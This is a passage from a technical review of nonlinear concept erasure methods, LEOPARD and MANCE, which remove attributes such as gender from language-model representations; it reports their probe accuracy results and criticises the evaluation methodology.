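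*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which aims to prevent neural networks, as well as linear classifiers, from recovering the concept. It learns an orthogonal projection that makes the classes' whole distributions similar, not just their means. Matching distributions approximately does not guarantee equal means, so the cascaded version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

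This first LEACE step helps considerably. On the biographies, a neural network identified gender with 98.6% accuracy after LEACE alone. When LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, adding the LEACE step lowered gender accuracy from 82.1% to 55.9%, where chance was 53.5%. It also lowered profession accuracy from 75.5% to 65.5%.

Saillenfest and Lemberger do not specify the training data for these accuracy probes. They also report description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with a probe's help, which they computed on training data. For 100,000 biographies, the cascaded eraser that kept 150 dimensions scored 192.2 kilobits, while sending 100,000 binary labels without a probe takes only 100 kilobits. The probe must have made many confident mistakes, so a higher score here may reflect a badly overfitted probe as much as a better eraser.

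Avitan and colleagues' method, MANCE, repeatedly trains a neural network to detect the attribute and shifts each vector slightly to make the network fail. It allows only shifts that resemble the variation among nearby natural vectors. One version starts with LEACE. Another, MANCE++, also deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most.

They stop at variances because they think about 7,000 examples give stable estimates of these directions but not of more complex differences. Even the variance estimates may be unstable for the widest model, which has 5,376 coordinates. With 3,600 examples per class and a true variance of 1 in every direction, chance alone would make the classes' variances appear to differ by almost 4 in some direction. The problem should be smaller for real vectors, which vary mainly along far fewer directions.

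When allowed five points of damage, MANCE++ left an average leak of 0.0 points across the 38 settings that met the limit. The probes were trained on the same erased vectors that MANCE had adjusted until similar networks could no longer predict the concept, so they could miss a nonlinear leak for the same reason that a transferred linear probe misses a linear one. Avitan and colleagues also selected the step whose test accuracy was closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of a score near 50% is about one point, so choosing among up to 60 rounds could hide a leak of a point or two.
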